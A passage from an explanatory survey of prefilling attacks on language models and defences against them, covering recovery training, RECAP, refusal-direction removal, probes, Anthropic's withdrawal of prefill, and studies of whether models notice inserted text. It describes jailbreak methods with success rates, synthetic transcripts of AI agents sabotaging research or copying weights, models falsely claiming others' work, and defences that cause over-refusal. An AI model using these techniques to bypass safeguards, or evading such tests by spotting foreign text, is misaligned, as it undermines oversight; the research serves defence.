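| Optimized text added to the prompt | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Repeated sampling with varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

On AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary instructions, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The last two attacks in the table make a compliant opening more likely without prefilling it, so a model that can recover from such an opening should resist them better, and this one did. The prefilling results are less surprising, because the test prefills had at most 40 tokens and the training covered up to 100.

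*SafeThinker* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applied the same recipe, with the same settings, to a copy of Llama 3 8B. Prefills of 10 to 40 tokens succeeded 68.5% to 81.5% of the time on the original model and 0.6% of the time on the copy. The copy is part of a larger system. A classifier blocks requests that look harmful and sends those that look harmless to the copy, while both models work on the uncertain ones. Prefills succeeded slightly more often against the whole system than against the copy alone, at 3.3% to 5.5%, but the system did better against several attacks on the prompt.

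Training on recovery examples protects against prefilling better than extra safety training without them. Xie and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on the same data with and without harmful beginnings. Prefilling succeeded 82.7% of the time after ordinary refusal training, only slightly below the original 86.8%, and 3.0% of the time after recovery training. However, recovery training raised the success rate of attacks that put optimized text in the prompt from 24% to 50%, whereas Qi and colleagues had seen that rate fall on Llama 2. Whether recovery training also protects against attacks other than prefilling apparently depends on the model or the details of training.

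### Protecting the first five tokens during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on harmful examples removes safeguards quickly because it changes the first few tokens so fast. Qi and colleagues' other remedy is a loss function for fine-tuning that slows down learning at those positions. Let ρ be the probability that the model now gives to a training token, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The loss multiplies the usual gradient for that token by

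w = 2 / (1 + ρ^β)

At the start ρ is 1, so w is also 1 and learning proceeds as usual. As the token becomes more likely than it was originally, w shrinks, and the position weight β determines how quickly. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for all later ones. If fine-tuning has made a token ten times as likely as before, w is about 0.48 at the first position and 0.89 at positions after the fifth. At the second to fifth positions it is about 0.02, so learning almost stops there.

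This loss cut the attack success rate after harmful fine-tuning from 88.9% to 4.6%. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to adopt a completely obedient persona, it cut the rate from 79.5% to 8.1%. The model could still learn useful tasks. The loss lowered its score from 51.7 to 50.1 at summarizing conversations and from 99.1 to 98.5 at writing database queries. Its accuracy on school mathematics fell more, from 41.7% to 37.4%, although Gemma's did not fall.

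A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could impose this loss, but someone training a downloaded model can use the standard one. The loss preserves the shallow safeguard without deepening it, so there is no reason to expect it to help against prefilling. Recovery training does help against prefilling, but the model that Qi and colleagues trained this way was still vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples.

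Using both wouldn't automatically fix this. Recovery after 50 harmful tokens depends on what the model predicts for the 51st, and the loss barely limits how much fine-tuning can change that prediction. To protect recovery as well, a developer would need strong weights much further into the reply, which would probably interfere more with learning new tasks.

### Rewarding recovery from bad reasoning

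Peng and colleagues adapted the idea to reasoning models after finding that a model becomes less safe when it has to continue a less safe model's reasoning. Their method, RECAP, dates from October 2025, and they revised the paper in August 2026. It uses reinforcement learning, so the model has to find its own way back to a good answer. Training works as follows:

1. For half of the safety-related prompts, the software fills the start of the thinking block with 500 words of bad reasoning. On harmful prompts, this reasoning is unsafe. On harmless prompts, it is over-cautious and leads towards a refusal.
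2. The model continues the reasoning and writes a final response. It does this several times for each prompt.
3. A reward function scores only the final response.
4. Training makes the tokens of above-average attempts more likely and those of below-average attempts less likely, but skips the prefilled tokens.

The unsafe reasoning came from DeepSeek's distilled Qwen-7B. Peng and colleagues took the over-cautious reasoning from the same model after fine-tuning it on safety data until it tended to refuse too much.

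The size of each update depends on how an attempt's reward R compares with the others for the same prompt:

A = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of eight attempts recover and earn a reward of 1, and the others earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. A is then about 1.73 for each successful attempt and −0.58 for each failure. If training included the prefilled tokens, a successful recovery would also make the unsafe reasoning before it more likely. Leaving them out means the model learns only from the tokens it wrote.

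The prefills also give a model practice at recovering from bad openings, which it gets little of in ordinary reinforcement learning if it rarely starts badly. Peng and colleagues compared RECAP with the same reinforcement learning without prefills. They trained two of DeepSeek's distilled models on 1,000 harmful prompts, 1,000 harmless prompts that tend to provoke refusals, and 3,000 mathematics problems, which never had prefills. In the table, the first four rows show the percentage of safe responses, the next two show the percentage of helpful responses to harmless prompts, and the last three show the percentage of correct answers.

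| Test | Llama-8B, original | Llama-8B, no prefills | Llama-8B, RECAP | Qwen-14B, no prefills | Qwen-14B, RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | 57.8 | 96.8 | 99.7 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| StrongReject, unsafe reasoning prefilled | 45.1 | 79.2 | 98.7 | 80.5 | 98.1 |
| WildJailbreak | 24.4 | 72.9 | 88.8 | 77.6 | 91.7 |
| Fortress | 60.8 | 68.9 | 86.8 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| XSTest, harmless | 90.4 | 78.0 | 91.9 | 96.8 | 96.8 |
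| Fortress, harmless | 90.0 | 82.8 | 91.8 | 95.0 | 97.6 |
| MATH-500 | 81.0 | 82.2 | 83.6 | 88.8 | 90.0 |
| GSM8K | 90.3 | 93.7 | 93.7 | 97.2 | 97.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 70.0 | 66.7 | 70.0 | 86.7 | 86.7 |

Peng and colleagues report average gains of 12.3% on direct harmful prompts, 21.0% on jailbreaks and 7.8% on over-refusal, compared with training without prefills. These are relative gains, equal to about 10, 15 and 6 percentage points. Nearly all of the gain on direct harmful prompts comes from the test with prefilled reasoning, because on plain harmful prompts, training without prefills already made at least 96.8% of responses safe.

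The jailbreak result (WildJailbreak and Fortress in the table) is more impressive because those tests contain no prefilled reasoning. Practice at recovering from bad reasoning it didn't write seems to help a model when a deceptive prompt causes its own reasoning to go wrong. On prompts without prefills, though, the model trained without them was safer early in training, and the RECAP model overtook it only later.

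RECAP also made the 8-billion-parameter model both safer and less prone to refuse harmless requests, which none of the nine defences that Ri and colleagues tested did. However, the improvement on harmless prompts over the original model was under two points, and RECAP was not among those nine defences, so it hasn't been tested on their harder harmless prompts. Its clearer benefit was avoiding the drop in helpful responses on XSTest, from 90.4% to 78.0%, that training without prefills caused.

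RECAP preserved the models' mathematical ability and may have improved it slightly. On MATH-500, the smaller model scored 1.4 points higher than with training without prefills, and the larger model 1.2 points higher, a difference of six or seven problems. On AIME, the two versions of the smaller model differed by one problem. Total output length hardly changed.

### How much bad reasoning to use, and what kind

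Peng and colleagues varied the training of the 8-billion-parameter model to see what the method depends on. Prefilling any share of the harmful prompts from 25% to 100% made the model safer than prefilling none. The benefit peaked at an intermediate share, and higher shares also made the model less helpful on harmless prompts. If every harmful prompt came with bad reasoning, the model got no training in starting well on its own. Longer prefills generally helped up to 500 words, but at 700 both safety and helpfulness declined.

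The most informative test replaced the unsafe reasoning with safe reasoning about harmful prompts. This left the model less safe than training with no prefills. The model could earn the reward by continuing from a good start, so it did not learn to start well or to recover from a bad start. Supplying a safe opening can therefore improve a model's answer to a user but be a poor choice during this kind of training.

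The results in the table could overstate how well recovery generalizes, because the unsafe reasoning in the test came from a smaller model from the same family as the one that generated the unsafe reasoning for training. Peng and colleagues partly addressed this by training Qwen3-4B with unsafe reasoning from a small Llama model. Qwen3-4B then gave safe responses to 99.7% of prompts with prefilled reasoning, the same rate as when the training reasoning came from the distilled Qwen model.

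They also tried attacks aimed at the method. When an attacker supplied the entire reasoning and left the model only the final response to write, the two RECAP models still responded safely 98.1% and 96.5% of the time, compared with 70.3% and 73.5% after training without prefills. The models could not correct the reasoning inside the thinking block, so the training must also have changed how they answer after bad reasoning. Resetting the reasoning to a bad start over three rounds lowered safety only from 98.7% to 97.4%.

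Attacks on the prompt succeeded more often. Against five kinds that the training had not included, such as requests disguised as code, the 8-billion-parameter model gave safe responses 78.9% to 88.1% of the time. That is much better than the 51.9% to 71.0% after training without prefills, but at least one attempt in nine still succeeded.

### Training with the refusal signal removed

Recovery examples and RECAP put the model in a bad position by changing its text, while other methods do so by changing its activations. Xie and colleagues' method, DeepRefusal, randomly removes the refusal direction during training, so that the model has to learn to refuse without it. The method removes the direction at a given layer and token only if two random draws, each with probability p, both succeed. With p at 0.5, this happens for about a quarter of layer-token pairs.

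Training with the refusal direction removed did not, on its own, protect Llama 3 8B from prefilling. The full method adds replies that start with 20 to 25 harmful tokens. After this training, prefilling attacks succeeded only 0.4% of the time, and attacks that removed the refusal direction succeeded 0.2% of the time. The two kinds of training complement each other, but removing the direction more often during training also makes the model more cautious. Over-refusal rose from 20.0% with recovery examples alone to 28.5% when the probability of removal, p, was 0.5, and to 49.5% when p was 1.

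Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, argue that hardening a single refusal mechanism isn't enough. They borrow the term "fail-closed" from systems that deny access when a part breaks. Their training finds a direction that controls refusal, removes it, and trains the model to refuse anyway. It then looks for a new direction, removes both, trains again, and continues for ten rounds. After k rounds, the removal changes the activations h to

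h′ = h − QQᵀh

where the columns of Q are k perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span all the directions found so far. On harmless prompts, a KL penalty keeps the model close to the original.

Removing all ten directions raised the attack success rate on Llama 3 8B only from 0% to 1%. When Coalson and Hong removed only the latest direction in each round of training, the model also acquired several directions that could cause refusal. But removing all of these brought the success rate to 97%, so they were not independent backups. The last five directions from the full method were barely active on any of the prompts, which suggests that single directions don't capture all of the redundancy.

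Across five models and six attacks on the prompt, the attacks' average success rate was 1.6% after fail-closed training, compared with 2.1% to 11.1% after four other training methods. The difference between 1.6% and 2.1% was not statistically significant. Training on recovery examples had the 11.1% rate, mostly because it barely worked on one model, Gemma 2 9B. Fail-closed training also made the models more cautious, lowering the average share of harmless but alarming questions they answered from about 92% to about 80%. The other four methods lowered it to about 61% or less.

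Coalson and Hong then tested prefilling, which their training had not included. The average success rate across the five models and prefills of 5 to 25 tokens fell from 49.6% to 21.7%. It was at most 5.5% for three of the models but stayed between 83.5% and 87.5% for Llama 3 8B, even though attacks on the prompt succeeded least often against that model, at 0.5%.

That is close to the 83.7% Xie and colleagues found for the same model when they left out the harmful beginnings. In both cases, the model learned to refuse without its usual internal signal, but always from the first word of the reply. Strengthening the signal evidently doesn't teach every model to use it in the middle of a reply. Coalson and Hong accept that some models may need explicit training on prefills. They did not test reasoning models.

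A newer method tries to hide the refusal direction. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, train models so that harmful and harmless prompts overlap along the direction that an attacker would estimate and remove. They include a version of recovery training that draws a new compliant opening for each harmful prompt at every step. On Qwen2.5-7B, they scored how harmful the replies were after a prefilled opening, on a scale from 0 to 1:

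| Training | Without recovery training | With recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.101 | – |
| ReFAT, which trains with the refusal direction removed | 0.532 | 0.199 |
| INSEP | 0.062 | 0.022 |

ReFAT made this model about five times as harmful after a prefilled opening as it had been with no defence. Adding recovery training reversed most of that increase, but the model remained more harmful than the original. Defending a model against one way of disabling refusal can therefore make it more vulnerable to another.

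Brugere and colleagues also show why a low harm score can mislead. Latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations during training, had the lowest average harm after prefilling, 0.003, but it made one small Llama model refuse 86% of harmless prompts. Another method made the same model give evasive replies. When asked how to write a controversial blog headline, it replied that it wasn't sure what "controversial" meant. A harm classifier counts such replies as safe, although the model has become less useful without becoming better at recognizing harm.

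### What counts as deep

Ideally, according to Qi and colleagues, a model would be unlikely to continue a harmful answer, however many of its tokens were already written. Their training covers at most the first 100 tokens. To test much longer prefills, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT model to write harmful answers. These averaged more than 3,500 tokens, so the training by Qi and colleagues would cover less than 3% of an answer of that length.

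Training on recovery examples nearly solves the problem for short prefills like those in the training data, at least on the small models that researchers have tested. In three separate studies, it reduced attack success rates to between 0.2% and 4.5%. It helps less at prefill lengths that the training didn't cover. With 500 harmful tokens prefilled, Gemma 2 9B refused at most about 1% of requests before recovery training and 47% to 61% after it, depending on the dataset. This shows that the model learned something more general than how to respond to the prefixes it had seen, though it still continued the harmful answer about half of the time.

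A prefix can also be unfamiliar because of where the harmful text appears. Recovery examples always put this text at the start of the reply, so they don't train a model to recover when it follows a stretch of proper refusal, as it does in Lyu and colleagues' attack.

Further fine-tuning can also remove a model's ability to recover. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the recovery-trained Gemma 2 model on harmless instructions, and after 50 steps its refusal rate with 100 tokens prefilled had fallen from 90% to 10%. Qi and colleagues had found that recovery training made Llama 2's safety more durable under harmless fine-tuning than the original model's. Both findings can hold, since safety can be more durable than the original model's and still be easy to undo.

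Zhang and colleagues' own method, Any-Depth Alignment, leaves the model unchanged and checks the reply as the model writes it. They had found that inserting the tokens that open an assistant's turn partway through a harmful answer often makes the model refuse. At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, one version of the method copies the text so far and adds these tokens to the copy. If the model then starts to refuse within 20 tokens, the method stops the original reply and shows the refusal. Otherwise, it discards the copy and lets the original continue.

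The other version inserts the same tokens but uses a probe to read the model's activations at those tokens. On Gemma 2 9B with 500 harmful tokens prefilled, the version that waits for a refusal caught 79% to 94% of harmful replies, and the probe caught at least 99.7%. Zhang and colleagues trained the probe on replies cut off at 500 tokens, but it still caught nearly 100% at 2,500 tokens in all the models whose activations they could read. After 1,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning, the probe still caught more than 99% of harmful replies with 100 tokens prefilled.

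As replies got longer, harmful and harmless text became harder to tell apart with a probe at the reply's last token, but easier with one at the inserted tokens. A longer harmful answer gives the probe more evidence but also gives the model more text to continue. This probably explains why the probe does well at depths where recovery training begins to fail.

The probe is the only one of these methods that worked at every depth the researchers tried, but it only detects the problem. The model itself would have carried on, and some harmful text may reach the user before the software stops it. Whoever runs the model can also leave the check out. Recovery training, by contrast, stays in the model's parameters when someone downloads the model, at least until they fine-tune it.

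## Who can set the opening: developer interfaces and downloadable models

A model needs to recover from a forced opening only if someone can force one. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can write whatever they like into its output. A developer who uses a model through a company's interface can do only what the company allows, and in February 2026 Anthropic stopped allowing prefilled replies on its new models.

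### Anthropic's change of policy

In 2025 Anthropic still recommended prefilling. Its guide suggested starting Claude's response with an opening brace to get JSON, a common data format, without a preamble, or with a character's name in brackets to keep Claude in a role through a long conversation. Anthropic already did not offer prefilling with extended thinking, so developers could set the opening of a direct answer but not the opening of the reasoning.

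Claude Opus 4.6 and later models return an error when a request ends with a partial reply, known as a prefill. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* announce the change in the entry for Opus 4.6, dated 5 February 2026. Earlier models still accept prefills, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which the company lists among its current models.

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* explains the removal by saying that models are now capable enough, and follow instructions well enough, that most tasks that once used prefilling no longer need it. This explains why developers can manage without prefilling, but not what anyone gains from removing it, and it doesn't mention misuse.

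According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, a report on the model's testing, the company's automated auditor can still prefill partial replies. Anthropic tells the model that scores the results that behaviour after such a prefill "does not reflect an opportunity for real-world misuse". So Anthropic thinks removing prefill for developers closed a route to misuse, but the report's footnote doesn't establish whether that was a motive.

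OpenAI's reason is clearer. In a forum post collected in *All of Ted Sanders's Comments + Replies*, Ted Sanders wrote that OpenAI disables prefilling "for safety" even though customers like the control it gives them. Sanders was urging Anthropic to do the same, so the comment must predate Opus 4.6. In one reply, someone evidently from Anthropic's side defended keeping the option, saying "we think Constitutional Classifiers are robust to prefill". These classifiers are separate models that screen requests and replies for dangerous content.

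### What developers are supposed to do instead

Anthropic's guide goes through the old uses of prefilling and suggests a replacement for each.

| Old use of a prefill | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|
| Fixing the output format | Structured outputs, or a tool that accepts only the allowed labels |
| Skipping an introduction | An instruction to answer directly |
| Getting past an unnecessary refusal | A clear request |
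| Continuing an interrupted reply | A user message that quotes where the reply stopped |
| Repeating a reminder in a long conversation | A reminder in the user's turn, or information supplied through a tool |

Only the first replacement can control which tokens the model writes. The others mostly give the model instructions, which it may not follow. Anthropic accepts this for introductions and advises developers to delete any the model still writes. The replacement for continuing a reply also changes the model's task. A prefill has the model continue directly from the interrupted sentence, while the new method has it start a fresh reply to a user who has quoted that sentence, so it may repeat some of the text or comment on the interruption first.

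The third row is the awkward one, because an opening that gets a model past a mistaken refusal can also get it past a correct one. Anthropic has some evidence that developers need the prefill less for this purpose. In its automated audit, Opus 4.6 had the lowest over-refusal rate of the Claude models compared.

In *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, the developer ProAndMax complained that the removal of prefilling came with no deprecation period and that prefills scattered across a codebase take time to replace. ProAndMax's fix was a small library that catches each prefill and turns it into an instruction to begin the reply that way. This stops the errors, but it only asks the model to use the opening, whereas a prefill forced it to.

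### Structured outputs are a form of suppression

Anthropic launched structured outputs in beta in November 2025, about three months before it withdrew prefilling. The developer sends a *schema*, a description of the fields the reply must contain and the type of each value. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the interface guarantees a matching reply "through constrained decoding".

Constrained decoding normally works by suppressing, at each step, every token that would break the required format, so the list of banned tokens changes as the text grows. When the format allows only one continuation, suppressing all the others forces the model to produce it. For example, a JSON reply with named fields has to start with a brace, which developers used to prefill themselves.

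In Anthropic's example, the model reads a customer's email and fills in a name, an address, a plan and whether the customer asked for a demonstration, which must be true or false. For a vaguer email, the model might give "true" a probability of 45%, "false" 5% and "unclear" 50%. With "unclear" banned, "true" rises to 90% and "false" to 10%. The program would then usually receive "true", with no sign that the model's most likely answer was unavailable. A developer who wants to know about doubtful cases has to include a value for them in the schema.

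A schema is better than a prefill for formatting because it applies to the whole reply. A prefilled brace fixes only one token, so the model can still leave out a field or add a closing remark.

The schema interface gives the developer less control over everything else, because Anthropic supports only part of the standard schema language and rejects schemas that are too complex. Anthropic explains that the constraints apply to Claude's direct output and not to its thinking, so that the model can think freely before it produces the structured output. Developers can't combine JSON outputs with a prefill, even on models that accept both separately.

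A strict format can still affect refusals. If a reply may contain only one of four letters, the model cannot refuse in words, and Epifantsev and colleagues found that merely asking for a letter weakens a model's refusal signal. But on newer models, a refusal doesn't always depend on the model's words. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes safety classifiers that can decline a request and return a refusal status to the developer's program.

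### Other controls that have gone

Prefilling was the first of several controls over Claude's output that Anthropic withdrew in 2026. The release notes and model guides list the others.

| Control | Models that reject it |
|---|---|
| Writing the start of the reply | Claude 4.6 and later |
| Setting a number of thinking tokens | Claude 4.7 and later |
| Changing the sampling settings, such as temperature | Opus 4.7 and 4.8 |
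| Turning thinking off | Fable 5 and its successors, Opus 5.5 |
| Requiring the model to call a tool | Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 |

Most of these settings affect the opening. Turning thinking off removes the reasoning that would otherwise come first, and requiring a tool call rules out an ordinary text reply. Sampling settings affect how often a rare opening appears, which is why repeated sampling with varied settings worked as an attack on Llama 2.

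The remaining control on Opus 5.5 is an effort level, which influences how much the model thinks. An outside developer could run almost none of the earlier sections' reasoning experiments on it. Even the benign ones are ruled out, because neither developers nor attackers can prefill the thinking block, whether with a safety phrase or with something harmful.

### The check on thinking blocks

A developer who can't write the model's reasoning might still change the messages around it. With each new message, the developer's program sends Anthropic the whole conversation, including the model's earlier thinking blocks, which Anthropic has encrypted. Until recently, the program could alter the earlier messages and leave the thinking blocks in place.

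Anthropic began checking for this with Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and applies the same check to Opus 5.5. The interface compares the system instructions, tools and messages before each thinking block with those present when the model wrote it. If anything differs, the request fails, unless the developer has chosen to have the affected blocks removed, in which case the model answers without seeing its earlier reasoning. On Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic enforces the check by default only for accounts created since 31 August 2026, while on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 it enforces the check for everyone.

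Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* presents the check as a defence against *distillation*, which has little to do with refusals. Distillation here means training another model on Claude's reasoning without authorisation. A user could edit the conversation before an encrypted block to get Claude to print the reasoning inside it.

The check stops anyone from presenting reasoning the model wrote in one situation as its reasoning in another. Harmless programs can fail it too, such as one that updates a reminder in its system instructions between messages. Anthropic now offers ways to add instructions, change tools or summarise old messages without editing what came before.

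The check doesn't establish that the model wrote the rest of its side of the conversation. The interface still accepts complete replies that the developer made up, as long as they come earlier in the conversation. If a made-up reply was already there when the model produced its first thinking block, the check passes because nothing has changed since. A developer can also edit the history and remove the thinking blocks.

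Anthropic treats such *full-turn prefills* as separate from, and weaker than, prefilling part of a reply. This fits the evidence on where safety training has its effect, because after a complete fake reply the model starts a new turn and can again refuse from the first word. A partial reply removes that chance. Opus 4.6 was only slightly less vulnerable to full-turn prefills than its predecessor.

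### Companies that still offer prefilling

DeepSeek offers the feature Anthropic withdrew, under the name *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)*. The developer switches to a test version of the interface, ends the conversation with a partial reply and marks it as a prefix. DeepSeek's example starts the reply with the marker that opens a Python code block and stops the model at the closing marker, so the output contains only code. SiliconFlow, which hosts open-weight models, has a similar setting for its language models.

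Mistral also appears to offer prefilling. *Pre-fix Assistant Messages*, a guide to LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to many companies' models, lists Mistral alongside DeepSeek and Anthropic. The guide doesn't distinguish the Claude models that accept prefills from those that don't. In its example, a user asks who won the 2022 World Cup, the developer supplies the whole answer by forcing the reply to start with "Argentina", and the model finishes the sentence.

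Some OpenAI models let developers bias individual tokens, but this is a poor substitute for setting the opening. The bias applies at every position, so it works well for banning a word, but a bias strong enough to force a word at the start would force it again at the next token.

DeepSeek has less to gain than OpenAI or Anthropic from removing the prefill feature, because it publishes models for anyone to download. Someone running one of these models can force or suppress any token, write the thinking block, change the chat template or remove the software's checks. In a February 2026 survey for the research organisation FAR.AI, Struppek and colleagues found that every family of open-weight models they tested was vulnerable to prefilling. A hosting company can refuse to pass on a prefill or can monitor the prompt, but a downloaded model comes with only the defences trained into it.

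### What the withdrawal costs and what it prevents

Removing prefilling from a closed model prevents outsiders from directly starting the model's reply partway through a harmful answer. This attack usually worked on Claude Sonnet 4 in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

It doesn't stop someone from trying to reach the same position through the prompt, or by trying again. The imaginary model A from the first section gives a harmful reply 2.8% of the time in ordinary use, so 100 independent attempts have about a 94% chance of producing at least one. But those attempts cost money and pass through the company's monitoring, so the attack becomes slower and easier to notice.

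How much removing prefilling helps also depends on the other safeguards. If the classifiers really are robust to prefilling, removing it adds little protection in the areas they cover. On Opus 5.5 these include biology and cybersecurity, where misuse could do the most damage. Removing prefilling would then help mainly with harmful requests outside those areas, where the model's own refusal matters more.

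Most developers seem to have lost fairly little. Structured outputs handle formatting better than prefilling did, and a stray introduction is easy to delete. People who need the model to continue an exact text, especially researchers, have the strongest complaint. Safety studies often rely on prefilling, as *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* notes. Without it, an outside tester would have no direct way to tell the imaginary models A and B apart, because they differ much only after a compliant opening.

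Anthropic can still run that test, because it kept partial prefills for its own auditor. It finds them only modestly useful, mainly for getting a model to describe itself, and has told the auditor to use fewer of them. They would be much more useful to a researcher studying how models recover from a bad opening. The company could offer the same access to approved outside researchers with very little loss of protection. Otherwise, research on forced openings must rely on open-weight models and older closed ones, and the results may not apply to the models that most need testing.

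## Whether models notice words they did not write

Testers sometimes want to know how a model behaves once it has started doing something wrong. A model may do this too rarely to wait for, so the testers write the start themselves. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* describes one such test, which used 500 synthetic transcripts, written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, of AI agents sabotaging research, copying model weights to places they shouldn't, or opening data without permission. The researchers cut each transcript off late in the story and presented it to the tested model as its own work. The model wrote the next step, and a judge model decided whether the misconduct continued.

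Recent models usually stop when they are given a transcript in which misconduct has already begun. They might stop their own misconduct too, or they might have noticed that somebody else wrote the transcript. A hypothetical model might continue 60% of the misconduct it had begun itself, but always stop when it recognises that somebody else wrote the text. If it recognises 88% of the test transcripts, it continues the misconduct in only 0.12 × 0.60, or about 7%, of them. It would pass the test about 93% of the time, even though it would continue most of its own misconduct.

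When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 said 88% of the time that the earlier messages weren't its own. The researchers had no transcripts of Opus 4.5 really behaving this badly, so they couldn't check whether it would deny writing those too.

A model has no record of who wrote each token, so it can only detect inserted words by inferring from the text that it probably would not have written them. A prefill test correctly measures how the model continues the inserted text, but the model might never produce anything like that text on its own.

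### Detection and resistance

The researchers' main experiment used harmless either-or questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters, because a model might reject harmful text for the harm alone. They asked each of 1,527 questions in seven wordings and kept those on which a model always made the same choice, which left 652 for Opus 4.5. Then they inserted text that favoured the other option in one of three places:

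- the model's reasoning, cut off in mid-sentence
- the first 25 or so words of its answer
- a complete earlier reply, after which the user asked for a final choice.

*Resistance* is the share of cases in which the model's final choice departs from the inserted text. *Detection* is the share in which the model, asked afterwards whether all of its earlier text was its own, says no. It had to answer this at once, without reasoning. A model that always said no would detect everything, so the researchers also report

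balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of inserted text flagged + share of own text accepted)

which is 50% for guessing. With inserted reasoning, Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 67.6%. It never flagged its own untouched text, so the second share is 100% and the first is about 35%. It resisted in 48.6% of cases.

The two often came apart. These are approximate shares for Opus 4.5, partly calculated from the published rates:

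| Place of the inserted text | Noticed and resisted | Noticed but followed | Resisted without noticing | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 24% | 11% | 25% | 40% |
| Start of the answer | 7% | 28% | 12% | 53% |
| Earlier reply | 5% | 4% | 28% | 63% |

If noticing and resisting were unrelated, they would coincide in about 17% of the reasoning cases, so they are somewhat related there. At the start of the answer, they are almost unrelated. Across all the models, places and directions of argument, the correlation between balanced accuracy and resistance was only 0.08, so how often a model notices foreign text barely predicts how often it will resist.

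Even in the first row, reversing itself may have led the model to suspect tampering, rather than the other way around. The researchers asked about tampering after the model had replied, and a model that has just reversed itself can see a contradiction in its transcript. When Opus 4.5 explained why it suspected an earlier reply, it cited such a contradiction half the time.

The 35% also underestimates the model's ability to detect inserted reasoning. With the most effective version of the question, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of it. Warning the model in advance that someone might have inserted text raised its resistance by 17 to 45 percentage points, depending on where the text was inserted.

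### What gives the text away

To separate the style of the inserted text from its argument, the researchers had other models rewrite it in their own words. They also tried text that argued for the option the tested model already preferred. For Opus 4.5, the two changes had nearly opposite effects:

| Change to the inserted text | Odds of detection | Odds of resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Another model's style | multiplied by 4.7 | little or no change |
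| An argument against the model's preference | multiplied by 1.7 | multiplied by 32 |

Style mainly affects whether the model labels the text as foreign, and preference mainly affects whether it returns to its usual answer. The 32 is less impressive than it looks, because a model unaffected by the inserted text would still count as resisting when the text opposed its preference and as complying when the text agreed with it.

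The finding about style comes from three Claude models. For Gemini 3 Flash, the direction of the argument affected detection but the style didn't, and the other four models hardly detected anything. Some of those four did detect rewrites when the style changed more. Gemma 3 27B flagged 96% of the text after a rewrite in cutesy internet baby talk, but only 1% after a rewrite in capitals with exclamation marks.

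A further test, closer to what safety evaluators care about, used 331 questions about ethics and about statements such as a wish for more power. With inserted reasoning, Opus 4.5's resistance rose from about 49% to 87%, while its balanced accuracy fell from about 67% to 53%, close to guessing. In its replies, it blamed the question for being loaded or treated the inserted text as its own overthinking, and it essentially never suggested that someone else had written the text.

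That is mildly reassuring about the misconduct test. A model can reject bad text because of its content, and would presumably reject the same text if it had written it. But that test's transcripts were much longer and came from another company's model, so they contained many more clues that the model being tested hadn't written them.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

The researchers also asked models about ordinary transcripts, some written by the model itself and some by other models. Accuracy depended heavily on the material. With one wording of the question, Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 80% on programming tasks and 52% on casual chats, while GPT-5.2 had 41% and 74%.

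Some of this came from the testing software rather than from recognising authorship. The software attached an encoded tag to GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded them. People reading the transcripts in the viewer couldn't see the tag, but the tested models could, and Opus 4.5 cited it as evidence of tampering. Keeping the tag instead of removing it shifted Opus 4.5's answers about chats by 24 percentage points. Its answers about programming tasks shifted by about 8 points in the opposite direction, though that comparison had only 47 transcripts.

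Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a programming transcript as their own if the work in it had succeeded. When Gemini was shown a successful fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5, it claimed the fix and added, "I remember the whole thinking process."

Claude Opus 4.6 had the opposite habit. It disowned almost every programming transcript, including most of the successful ones it had written. An evaluator who showed it only transcripts it had not written would have concluded that it spotted them almost perfectly. Its balanced accuracy rose from 54% with the original question to 86% when the question explained how prefilling works and what signs to look for. The model could therefore tell the difference, but its default answer hid this ability.

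In the main experiment, the researchers put the inserted reasoning after a visible thinking tag in the reply, because closed models don't let outsiders write in their real thinking block. Opus 4.5 cited an odd structure, such as this tag, in 97% of its explanations for flagging inserted reasoning. But the published examples of its untouched replies also contain the tag, and it flagged none of its untouched replies in the main test. Either the tag leads the model to flag text only in combination with something else, or the explanations don't describe what the model was responding to.

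### Other evidence on recognition

No independent group seems to have repeated the main experiment yet. An earlier post by some of the same researchers, *Prefill awareness* (Africa, Souly and colleagues), found the ability inconsistent, shallow and rarely spontaneous. Spontaneous mentions were also rare in the later study. When 14 models simply had to continue conversations containing a replaced reply, each mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of cases. Failing to mention tampering is therefore poor evidence that a model didn't notice it.

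At about the same time, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, forced harmful openings on ten open-weight models and then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" When the opening had changed whether the model refused, the models still said they had intended the reply 25.3% of the time on average. Qwen3-14B did best, saying it had intended 12.7% of these replies and about 87% of its normal ones.

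The Qwen models evidently disowned these replies because the openings were harmful, not because they recognized the text as foreign. When the foreign openings were harmless, they claimed their replies about as often as usual. The two larger Gemma models still reacted to harmless openings. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the refusal direction from six models, the difference between forced and normal replies nearly vanished in all of them, so disowning a reply seems to be partly a late form of refusal. This makes the 88% for misconduct transcripts harder to interpret, since the foreign text in those transcripts was also harmful.

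The wording of the question also mattered. When asked whether anyone had tampered with the reply, three of the Qwen models almost always answered no, even when someone had.

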